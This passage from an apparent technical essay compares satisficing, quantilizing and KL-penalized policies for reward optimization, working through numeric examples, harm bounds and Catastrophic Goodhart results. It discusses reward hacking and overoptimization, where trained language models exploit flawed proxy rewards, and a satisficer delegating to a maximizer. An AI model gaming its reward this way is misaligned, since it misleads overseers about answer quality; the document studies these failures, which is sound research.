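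The problem gets worse when the menu includes extreme rewards. In the example with E, the agent that kept its average at 8.0 scored below 8 on 46 percent of its answers, up from 21 percent without E. The standard deviation of its reward rose from 2.2 to 6.2. If E were worth 1,000 instead of 20, the reference policy would average 13.2 without any tilt. The agent would then give A half the time, because giving E once in a hundred answers would be enough to meet the target.

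Some later versions of Safe RLHF move away from a plain average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions one that requires a high-confidence safety guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* describes an agent with an average target but no KL penalty. The agent makes a series of choices and tries to bring the expected total of one or more measurements into an acceptable range. For example, it might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At every step, it updates what it needs from the remaining steps to keep the expected total in range. The range can have an upper limit, so that too much is a failure as well as too little. If the range extends to the highest achievable total, the paper describes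 the agent as initially a form of satisficer.

With a single measurement, the agent picks one action freely and, if necessary, mixes it with another that brings the average back to the target. In the running example with a target of exactly 8, an agent that picked E could balance it with A, giving E 40 percent of the time and A 60 percent. Every answer would then miss the target by at least 8 points. The paper suggests preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low, and it proposes several safety criteria. It advises against fully optimizing the safety criteria and suggests combining them in a softmax-type rule that makes actions with worse scores less likely. This design therefore uses the exponential form to avoid maximizing, but its aspiration comes from the range for the expected total.

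The same framework allows targets for the probability of an event. Suppose the agent must give an answer worth 5 or more at least 99 percent of the time. The policy closest to the reference in KL divergence then gives A 1 percent of the time and multiplies the probabilities of B, C and D by 1.98, which makes it almost the threshold satisficer. A target for an average can therefore rule out most bad answers if the average is of Simon's two-valued payoff, but that payoff again requires a threshold for individual answers.

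When the target applies to the average of the original rewards, the tilt still favours every improvement. With E on the menu, the agent with a target of 8.0 has density ratios of 0.4 for A, 0.9 for B, 1.7 for C, 2.5 for D and 17 for E. If instead C improves from 8 to 9 on the original menu, the odds of C over D rise from 1.1 to 2.0, higher than the 1.8 under a fixed β. The threshold satisficer's odds stay at 3.

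This preference comes from the KL divergence, not the target, because an agent that reaches the same target in as few draws as possible again uses a cut-off. To average 8.0 on the original menu, it would always accept C and D, accept B one time in nine, and never accept A. It would need 4.3 draws on average, and C and D would have the same density ratio.

An average-reward target gives the tilt an aspiration level, but only if the agent's β adjusts to meet the target. Even then, the tilt favours every higher reward over every lower one.

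## Policies that stop rewarding improvement above a threshold

To stop a soft policy from favouring better answers above some level, the designer can stop its reward from rising there. The simplest way is to replace each reward with min(r, τ), the smaller of the reward and the aspiration level, and leave the rest of the formula alone:

π(a) = π0(a) · exp(β·min(r(a), τ)) / Z.

This is the capped tilt. It maximizes the expected capped reward minus the usual KL penalty.

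With τ = 5, the four answers have capped rewards of 0, 5, 5 and 5. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies A's reference probability by 1 and the other three by 12.2, which gives probabilities of about 0.08, 0.55, 0.28 and 0.09 after rescaling. The mean reward is 5.9, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary tilt. B, C and D all have a density ratio of 1.85, so the odds of C over D stay at 3 to 1, as they do for the threshold satisficer. Unlike that satisficer, the capped tilt still outputs A about 8 percent of the time. At β = 1 it outputs A 0.7 percent of the time, and as β grows its probabilities approach the threshold satisficer's, which are 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

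The match holds only when at least one option is acceptable. If τ is 9 and D is unavailable, the threshold satisficer searches forever, while the capped tilt at a high β always gives C. In this case, the capped tilt behaves like a satisficer who can fall back on the best option she has seen.

The rejection-sampling search of Ortega and colleagues also produces the capped tilt if the chooser sets its target U* to τ. An option worth τ or more then always passes when drawn, and an option below τ passes with probability exp(β·(r − τ)). In both cases the probability equals exp(β·(min(r, τ) − τ)), so the earlier proof still holds when capped rewards replace the original ones. With τ = 5, the search takes 1.85 draws on average instead of 7.5.

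Ortega and colleagues' theorem excludes values of U* below the maximum utility, but only those values affect the choices, as an aspiration level should. Increasing U* from 5 to 8 raises the mean reward from 5.9 to 7.4 and makes the chooser accept B less often.

### Hard and soft, capped and uncapped

In the capped tilt, the cap τ determines which differences in reward count, and β determines how strongly the policy responds to those differences. Combining a finite or unlimited β with a cap or no cap gives four policies. The last column shows how often each policy gives answer E, which has a reward of 20, when E is added to the menu with a reference probability of 0.01.

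| Policy | β | Cap | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Share of E if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Unlimited | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| Exponential tilt | 0.5 | None | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 8.0 | 92% |
| Threshold satisficer | Unlimited | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 2% |
| Capped tilt | 0.5 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 2% |

Lowering β makes a maximizer more likely to miss the best answer and a satisficer more likely to accept a bad one, but it doesn't turn one into the other. People who call the ordinary tilt satisficing mistake softness for a cap, probably because either one leaves a policy with less than the maximum reward.

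The capped tilt softly maximizes min(r, τ), but almost any policy softly maximizes some reward. Under the reward r that was fixed beforehand, the capped tilt gives an outcome no extra weight for scoring 10 rather than 8.

When an option's outcome is uncertain, its score depends on whether the designer caps the expected reward or the reward from each outcome. Suppose an option gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the cap is 5. The expected reward is 10, so the option reaches the cap if the designer applies it to the expected reward. If she caps each outcome instead, the option scores only 2.5, the average of 0 and 5. Capping outcomes makes the agent averse to risk, but a hard version of this agent still maximizes expected utility, with a different utility function. In a comment thread at Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI also points out that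 diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy that also levels off but needs no cap on the reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her quantilizer as a safer substitute for a maximizer. The reference policy might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. For a chosen fraction q, the quantilizer works as follows:

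1. Sort the options by expected reward, best first.
2. Go down the list, adding up reference probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Discard everything further down, and divide the reference probabilities of what is left by q.

An option that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability that fits. If several options tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

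For the four answers with q = 0.2, D contributes 0.05 and C contributes 0.15, which add up to q. Dividing each by 0.2 gives D a probability of 0.25 and C a probability of 0.75. With q = 0.1, only a third of C's probability fits, so the quantilizer gives C and D equally often. With q = 0.5, it includes B, C and D, so it is identical to the threshold satisficer with τ = 5. At q = 1 it is the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

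Above the cut-off the density ratio is flat at 1/q, which is why MIRI can describe quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, or choosing actions that "achieve some minimal threshold of expected utility". But the quantilizer's threshold is a rank, so adding 10 to every reward, subtracting 10 or doubling them all leaves the policy unchanged. The ordinary tilt is also unaffected by an added constant, but it changes when the rewards are doubled. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would exclude A whether the four rewards were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 or 1,000, 1,005, 1,008 and 1,010. Simon's seller, who has a fixed price, would accept none of the first set and any of the second.

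The "quantilising agent" in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses an absolute threshold. It explores until it has visited every state of its environment, then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a fixed number δ, goes there and stays. Like Simon's satisficer, it accepts any option that meets its threshold, but it doesn't stop searching when it finds the first one.

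Building a quantilizer also tends to turn the percentile into a reward threshold. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests starting with a policy the designer believes is safe, such as a language model, and sampling from it to estimate the reward at the chosen percentile. The system then keeps sampling until it finds an answer whose reward exceeds that estimate. Once the estimate is fixed, the system is a threshold satisficer, and a shift in rewards would change its behavior until someone estimated the percentile again.

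In the same comment, the commenter at Forethought recommends a simpler method as almost as good, drawing N answers and returning the best. Unlike a quantilizer's density ratio, this method's ratio rises with every step up the ranking, though it can never exceed N. With N = 5, the method returns A, B, C and D about 3, 30, 45 and 23 percent of the time, so their density ratios are 0.06, 1.0, 3.0 and 4.5. Best-of-N is therefore a soft maximizer that works by rank. The commenter considers it an open problem whether anyone can train a quantilizer directly, without sampling and filtering.

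### How the penalty shapes the density ratio

The quantilizer's flat top comes from a limit on the density ratio, and the quantilizer maximizes expected reward under that limit. *When to use quantilization* lists this among Taylor's results. Suppose π(a)/π0(a) may not exceed 1/q for any option. If an option is below its limit while the policy still uses a worse one, moving a little probability from the worse option to the better one raises expected reward. The optimal policy therefore gives each option its maximum allowed probability, starting from the best, until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the reference probabilities of those options add up to q, so the optimal policy is the quantilizer, which gives no probability to options below that point.

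Neither policy gives D extra weight over C. The quantilizer's restriction prevents it, while the capped tilt assigns C and D the same capped reward. The difference appears when the designer loosens the restriction. As q shrinks, the quantilizer shifts from B to C and finally to D alone. As the KL penalty shrinks, the capped tilt approaches the threshold satisficer and still gives D no extra weight over C.

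Other penalties give other shapes. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π(a)/π0(a) − 1)² over the reference policy, so it charges for the square of the change in each option's frequency. Let the penalty be 1/(2β) times this average. At the maximum, the derivative condition for every option in use is

r(a) − (1/β) · (π(a)/π0(a) − 1) = λ,

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The density ratio is then 1 + β·(r(a) − λ) where that is positive and zero elsewhere. At β = 0.5, λ is 4.4 for the four answers.

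| Answer | Reward | KL penalty (β = 0.5) | Chi-squared penalty (β = 0.5) | Ratio limited to 2 (q = 0.5) | Ratio limited to 5 (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2 | 5 |

An extra point of reward multiplies the ratio by 1.65 under the KL penalty and adds 0.5 to it under the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the penalties grows for extreme rewards. With E on the menu, the KL-penalized policy gives E 92 percent of the time, the chi-squared policy about 9 percent, and the q = 0.5 quantilizer 2 percent.

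The chi-squared policy gives A zero probability, so it resembles a threshold rule more than the tilt does, but its cut-off only excludes low rewards. Above λ − 1/β, or 2.4 in the example, the density ratio keeps rising with reward. This happens under any penalty that rises smoothly and ever more steeply with the ratio, because a higher reward can always offset a slightly higher marginal penalty. Changing the penalty can weaken the preference for D over C, but removing that preference requires either a hard limit on the ratio or a reward that stops rising.

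### Aspiration levels inside the choice rule

A group in Japan has tried something different, which is to write the aspiration level into the rule by which a learning agent compares its actions. Takahashi, Kohno and Uragami (2016), in *Cognitive Satisficing*, proposed the rule for problems in which an agent has more actions than it can afford to try. It is now called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. In a bandit problem, the agent scores each action by

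(share of past trials spent on the action) × (its average reward so far − τ),

and takes the action with the highest score.

Because of the multiplication, trying an action more often lowers its score if its average is below τ and raises its score if its average is above τ. Suppose the agent has tried one action 5 times with an average of 0.4 and another 10 times with an average of 0.6. If τ is 0.9, the scores are −0.17 and −0.20, so the agent chooses the first action, which has a lower average but has been tried less. Now suppose τ is 0.25, and the agent has tried one action 5 times with an average of 0.6 and another 10 times with an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.12 and 0.17, so the agent chooses the second action, which has a lower average but has been tried more.

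That is recognizably satisficing, but when two actions are equally familiar, the agent still prefers the one with the larger surplus above τ. It stops improving because the action it already uses takes up a growing share of the trials.

Shinriki and colleagues show that adding τ to every score leaves the choice unchanged and turns each score into a weighted average of τ and the action's observed mean, with the observed mean weighted by the action's share of the trials. The aspiration level τ can thus be read as the agent's default estimate of every action. In a simulation with τ = 0.6, they made the agent alternate for 100 steps between two actions that succeeded 20 and 80 percent of the time, then let it choose freely. It stopped choosing the worse action, and its estimate of that action drifted back towards 0.6 although it had forgotten none of the data. By step 1,000, the worse action's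 share of the trials is about 5 percent, which puts the estimate at 0.58.

### Softsatisficing

*Softsatisficing* (Kamiya, 2022), a doctoral thesis in Japanese, derives a random version of the rule from the case where no action reaches τ. The agent then keeps switching, because each trial of an action makes that action's score more negative. Over time the scores even out, so share × (τ − r) is the same for every action and each share is proportional to 1/(τ − r). Softsatisficing uses these shares as choice probabilities. Since 1/(τ − r) equals exp(−log(τ − r)), the rule has the form of a softmax in which −log(τ − r) replaces β·r. If an action meets τ, the agent takes it every time. Kamiya assumes that there is at most one such action, so the rule doesn't specify how to choose among several acceptable actions, which is where a satisficer and a maximizer differ most.

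Below the aspiration level τ, a given difference in reward changes the odds more under Softsatisficing when the answers are closer to τ, whereas under the tilt it changes them by the same factor everywhere. If τ is 12, the answers A, B, C and D fall short by 12, 7, 4 and 2 points, and their probabilities are 0.09, 0.15, 0.26 and 0.51. D is twice as likely as C because its shortfall is half as large. The same two-point advantage between rewards of 0 and 2 would multiply the odds by only 1.2, while the tilt would multiply them by 2.7 in both cases. If τ is 20, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.17, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.33. Kamiya describes this as random search when the goal is far away and directed search when it is close. The rule needs no temperature, because the aspiration level sets how selective it is.

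Kamiya tested the deterministic rule on nine actions with success rates of 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent, averaging over 1,000 runs. With the threshold τ at 0.85, only the best action qualified, and the agent chose it almost exclusively by the 400th trial. With τ at 0.5, the agent settled on one of the actions that met the threshold. With τ at 1.0, which no action could reach, it never stopped exploring, and after 1,000 trials its regret, or total shortfall from the best action, was about twice as large as with τ at 0.5. Softsatisficing performed about as well as the deterministic rule.

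The loss from an unreachable goal follows from the formula. At τ = 1.0, the agent chooses the best of the nine actions 35 percent of the time in the long run and loses about 0.22 per trial, or roughly 220 over 1,000 trials. Choosing at random would lose 0.4 per trial.

Shinriki and colleagues ran a larger comparison with eight actions, whose success rates they drew at random between 0 and 1 for each of 1,000 simulations. They included another satisficing method, SAT-UCB+, which picks among the actions whose observed average meets τ and explores optimistically if none does. They also included Thompson sampling as an optimizing baseline. When τ lay midway between the two highest success rates, Risk-sensitive Satisficing and Softsatisficing both had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. When τ was 1.0, regret for Risk-sensitive Satisficing and Softsatisficing grew linearly and was nearly identical.

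The first result is weaker support for satisficing than it appears. Only the best action meets an aspiration level set midway between the two highest success rates, and Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge that satisficing and optimizing are then equivalent. Setting the level there also requires knowing those two rates in advance. The experiment shows that a well-placed aspiration level helps an agent find the best action quickly, but it can't show a benefit from settling for less, because regret counts every shortfall from the best action as a loss.

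For the unreachable goal, they tested a version that lowers its aspiration level, τ. It compares the best-looking action with each of the others and sets τ just high enough to keep exploring any action that the data have not yet ruled out. Suppose two actions have observed averages of 0.8 and 0.5, and τ starts at 1.0. After two trials of the weaker action, τ is still 1.0, but it falls to 0.95 after five trials and 0.84 after ten. This version had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ even when τ started at 1.0, although the proof that regret stays finite for a well-chosen fixed level doesn't cover it.

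Simon's satisficer also lowers his standard when good options are hard to find, but he lowers it until an option meets it. The adjusted τ, by contrast, always stays slightly above the best average observed so far, so no action's average ever reaches it. As evidence accumulates, the agent settles on the action that looks best, much as a maximizer would.

### Rewards that level off in language-model training

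Developers of language models also reached the capped tilt while looking for a better reward to train on. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) aims for a model that samples from the reference policy, conditional on the answer being good. The threshold satisficer does this with a sharp definition of good, while Wang and colleagues use a probabilistic one. They pick a benchmark answer for each prompt and call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the benchmark.

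In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference is σ(r − r_b), where r_b is the benchmark's reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). By Bayes' rule, the reference policy conditioned on a good answer is proportional to π0(a)·σ(r(a) − r_b). An exponential tilt with β = 1 produces exactly this policy if the reward is

u(a) = log σ(r(a) − r_b).

Far below the benchmark, u rises point for point with the original reward. Above it, u flattens out and approaches zero.

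Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers, one that people would prefer to the benchmark 99 percent of the time and another that they would prefer 99.9 percent of the time. If the benchmark is already good, the two answers are practically the same, and a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them. Training on the raw reward still multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed reward.

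If B is the benchmark in the running example and β = 1, the transformed tilt gives A, B, C and D about 1, 43, 41 and 14 percent of the time. The raw tilt at the same β gives D 69 percent of the time. Under the transformed tilt, C and D have nearly equal density ratios, 2.75 and 2.87. Strictly speaking, this policy is still a soft maximizer, because a higher reward always gives a higher ratio. However, σ is 0.5 at the benchmark and never exceeds 1, so at β = 1 no answer can have more than twice the benchmark's density ratio, however high its reward. Under the raw tilt, an answer's density ratio relative to the benchmark's grows without bound as its reward increases.

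The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer would beat the helpfulness benchmark 90 percent of the time and the harmlessness benchmark 90 percent of the time, while another would beat them 45 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. The sums of their raw rewards are equal, because the second answer's higher harmlessness reward makes up for its lower helpfulness reward. Summing the transformed rewards instead makes the first answer 1.8 times as likely as the second, relative to the reference policy. Each property has its own aspiration level, and an answer has to do reasonably well on both.

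Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on public datasets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using many strengths of KL penalty. They judged the results partly with a larger reward model that wasn't used in training. For helpfulness, an answer counted as a win if it beat 85 percent of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. On each property, the transformed reward produced more wins at the same KL divergence. When they trained for both properties at once, the transformed reward did better at every level of divergence, while results with the sum of the raw rewards got worse as the policy moved far from its reference.

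*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests a limit on the reward more directly. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without improving the answers. Lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking and raised the trained model's win rate. Increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowers the inverse temperature from 100 to 10, had a similar effect. The resulting policies still differ, because a larger KL coefficient restricts how far the model moves from its starting point, while a ceiling stops rewarding improvement above a threshold.

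The shape of the ceiling also mattered. The paper recommends a reward that climbs quickly at first and then levels off gradually. A curve that started slowly and then saturated abruptly led to fewer wins early in training and to reward hacking later. A learning algorithm needs a slope to follow, and an abrupt curve is either steep or almost flat. This is some evidence against using a sharp cap like min(r, τ) as a training reward, even if it is the cleanest way to define a satisficer.

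### Who sets the threshold

All of these methods require someone to choose the level, and a bad choice can undo the satisficing. In the running example, if τ is 10 or more, the cap never applies and the capped tilt is the ordinary one. If τ is 0 or less, the policy is the reference policy, with a mean reward of 3.2. For language models, preference data determine a Bradley–Terry reward only up to a constant that can differ for every prompt, so a fixed level like 5 does not mean the same thing for different prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore need benchmark answers. For harmlessness they use variations of "I can't answer that", which come close to an absolute standard. For helpfulness they sample 64 answers to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and set the benchmark at the 85th percentile of their rewards. This benchmark is a rank, like the quantilizer's cut-off, so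 it rises and falls with the quality of the model's own answers.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same problem for quantilizers, asking where a trusted reference policy would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. It also cautions that adjusting this setting appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A cap could tempt designers in the same way, because each increase in τ raises the mean reward until τ exceeds the best option's reward.

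A cap also leaves the incentive to improve unchanged below the threshold. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* imagines a school that pays teachers according to their students' test scores. If pay depends only on reaching a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning have no reason to teach to the test, since they expect to pass anyway, but weak teachers still do it to reach the mark. Below τ, the capped tilt likewise favours each improvement exactly as the ordinary tilt does, so if no available answer reaches τ, it is a soft maximizer.

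The most serious objection is that a satisficer doesn't use reward to choose among acceptable answers, and some of them may be harmful in ways the reward doesn't capture. Suppose we add a harmful answer F with a reference probability of 0.02 and scale down the probabilities of the other four. If F has a reward of 5, it just meets the threshold, and the threshold satisficer gives it 3.9 percent of the time. The ordinary tilt gives it only 1.2 percent of the time, because it puts more weight on C and D. If F has a reward of 20, the satisficer still gives it 3.9 percent of the time, but the tilt gives it 96 percent of the time. The cap therefore helps when harmful answers have extreme scores, but makes things somewhat worse when they have middling scores and the highest-scoring answers really are the best.

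In both cases the satisficer gives F about twice as often as the reference policy does, so its safety depends on how often that policy produces harmful answers. The same dependence appears in MIRI's reply to the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that is a very effective way to reach an acceptable result. MIRI says a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under its reference policy. Ranking the options isn't necessary for this, because a threshold satisficer that draws from the same reference policy and accepts half of its options also delegates at most twice as often as that policy does. A satisficer that looks first at the plans most likely to succeed has no such limit, even with the same threshold.

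## What the difference means when the reward is flawed

The limit on delegation is one case of a general limit on harm. Suppose that each answer a does some harm h(a), which is zero or more, and that the proxy reward doesn't register it. (A proxy reward is the measured reward that stands in for what the designers want.) A policy's expected harm is then

the sum of π(a)·h(a) = the sum of π0(a) · (π(a)/π0(a)) · h(a).

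Replacing every density ratio on the right with the largest one cannot lower the total, so a policy's expected harm is at most its largest density ratio times the reference policy's expected harm. In the running example, the largest ratio is 7.5 for the tilt at β = 0.5 and 2 for the threshold satisficer with τ = 5. The bound holds even if nobody knows which answers are harmful.

### How large the factor can get

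The threshold satisficer's density ratio is either 0 or 1/p, where p is the reference probability of an acceptable answer, so its factor is 1/p. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy has a ratio of at most 1/q, which gives Taylor's bound. MIRI illustrates the danger with a system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If one in a million of the reference policy's trading plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

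The capped tilt's largest ratio is exp(β·τ)/Z. The acceptable options alone contribute p·exp(β·τ) to Z, so this ratio is at most 1/p, however large β is.

The ordinary tilt has no such ceiling. Its largest ratio is exp(β·r_max)/Z, where r_max is the best reward on the menu. This is also the mean number of draws in the rejection-sampling search when U* equals r_max, which helps explain the bound. A chooser who inspects 7.5 candidates on average sees 7.5 times as many harmful ones as someone who takes the first candidate, so she can choose a harmful one at most 7.5 times as often. Adding answer E, with a reward of 20 and a reference probability of 0.01, raises the tilt's largest ratio from 7.5 to 92, while the satisficer's stays at about 2.

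A policy does this much harm only if all the harm comes from the answers it favours most. This is the usual worry about proxy rewards, because a proxy can give an answer a very high score by overrating it.

The factors also multiply over successive decisions. An agent that satisfices separately at each of ten steps, with a factor of 2 each time, could follow a particular harmful sequence up to 1,024 times as often as its reference policy does. If it satisfices once, over whole plans, the factor stays at 2.

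A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare harms than a limit on the density ratio does. The tilt in the running example is 1.01 nats from its reference policy. If the reference policy does something disastrous once in a million choices, a policy within 1.01 nats of it could do the same thing almost 10 percent of the time, because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of each density ratio. With a density ratio of at most 2, the rate could rise only to two in a million.

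### Normal rewards and heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty lets the tilt go badly wrong depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. Suppose first that its rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The tilt multiplies the density, which is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)), by exp(β·r). Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and mean μ + β·σ². The log of the density ratio is β·(r − μ) − β²σ²/2, and its average under the tilted distribution is the KL divergence, β²σ²/2.

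Together, the two results imply that a tilt with a KL divergence of K nats raises the mean reward by σ·√(2K), the most any policy can gain at that divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive the same limit in a model of RLHF in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

Now suppose the proxy reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normal with variance 1. Since exp(β·(quality + error)) is a product of two exponentials, the tilt acts on each part separately. At β = 2, mean quality and mean error each rise by 2 points, and the tilted policy is 4 nats from the reference policy. A threshold satisficer at the same distance accepts the top 1.8 percent of answers and raises mean quality by 1.7 points. So when errors are independent and normal like this, the tilt does slightly better than the satisficer, even though the tilt's density ratio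 has no upper limit.

Now suppose large rewards are less rare, and the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t of at least 1. The mean reward is 2, but Z, the reference policy's average of exp(β·r), is infinite for every positive β because the exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks. So no tilt exists, and the objective J has no maximum.

To see why, suppose a policy draws with probability 100/t from the answers with rewards above t, and otherwise from the rest. Rewards above t average 2t, so this raises the mean reward by about 200. The KL divergence is at most (100/t)·log(t²), which is 0.18 nats at t = 10,000 and 0.003 nats at t = 1,000,000.

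| Policy | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold satisficer, τ = 10 | 20 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1% of choices above 10,000 | 202 | at most 0.18 | 1 million |
| 0.01% of choices above 1,000,000 | 202 | at most 0.003 | 100 million |

By KL divergence, the last policy is almost identical to the reference policy. By density ratio, it is the farthest from it.

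### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso generalize this example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−c·x) as x grows, for every positive c. They prove that if the reference policy's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

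The proof moves a share c/t of the probability onto rewards above t, as in the example. The resulting KL divergence is at most c/t times the log of 1/P(r > t). With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The theorem extends to language models because each token a model writes has a predictable effect on the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer.

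Suppose the proxy reward is true utility plus an error, and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed. Then a policy very close to the reference policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, but it can't have much more utility than the reference policy. This holds even if the error depends on utility. However, the theorem only shows that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training reaches one depends on the training dynamics.

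They also give a reassuring result. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the tilt's expected utility grows without limit as the KL coefficient shrinks. The normal example is a case of this. (Errors with an exponential tail are an awkward exception. They count as light-tailed under the paper's definition, but no tilt exists once β reaches the rate at which the tail decays.)

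This result requires independence. In one counterexample, utility is normally distributed with variance 1. The error is normally distributed with variance 4 for answers with utility between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The highest scores then come mostly from ordinary answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average utility back to zero.

A satisficer can also fail when the reward is flawed. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that conditions on the proxy reward being at least t, which is the threshold satisficer with τ = t. They suggest this policy could model a satisficing agent. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected utility approaches the reference level as t goes to infinity.

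For example, suppose utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has the 1/t² tail. A satisficer that accepts scores of at least 3 has an average utility of about 0.84. The average falls to 0.47 at a threshold of 5, 0.10 at 20, and 0.02 at 100. The satisficer therefore benefits from the proxy only if its aspiration level is moderate.

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two of them, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

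They then searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. If the chat model produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be more than 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The theorem, by contrast, describes large gains at low KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that its error is light-tailed.

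### What a cap fixes

Capping the reward at τ removes the failure in the theorem. Under min(r, τ), an answer that scores a million gets the same reward as one that scores τ, so moving a tiny share of choices onto enormous scores barely raises the average. Z is at most exp(β·τ), so the capped tilt exists at every β, and its largest density ratio is at most 1/p. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

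The cap has to apply to each answer. An aspiration level for the average reward gives no protection, because in the heavy-tailed example an agent can meet a target of 202 while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Capping the average itself doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that subtracts a KL penalty from a bounded function of the expected reward. Since the possible gain is limited, the best policies achieve it with a few extreme scores and almost no KL divergence, and their utility stays near that of the reference policy.

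Developers often adjust the KL coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value, but this has a different problem. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. They argue that once the average reward is large, the policy gains more by making its exploits more extreme and letting quality fall than by exploiting less often.

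A cap does not remove errors that lift bad answers over the threshold. If a reward model gives 6 points to an answer that deserves 1, a satisficer with τ = 5 accepts it as readily as a good one. If the true reward is heavy-tailed, the cap also introduces an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with heavy-tailed profits. If its designers clip the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

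### Over-optimization in experiments

Researchers have repeatedly found that optimizing a proxy reward too far makes answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized answers against the proxies with either reinforcement learning or best-of-N. The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods.

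For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold score is d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1. It falls back to zero at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the same formula fits methods like direct preference optimization (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

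Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, M comparisons can at best identify the top answer among roughly M candidates, and the best of M normal draws is about σ·√(2·log M) above average. The gain in true reward is therefore limited by both the KL divergence K and log M, and K should grow only as fast as log M. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises their upper bound by only 37 percent.

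They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, then applied both best-of-N and the exponential tilt to that pool. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-N and 99.1 percent under the tilt. A curve based on log M did almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. Finding each peak required the gold scores, which developers don't have.

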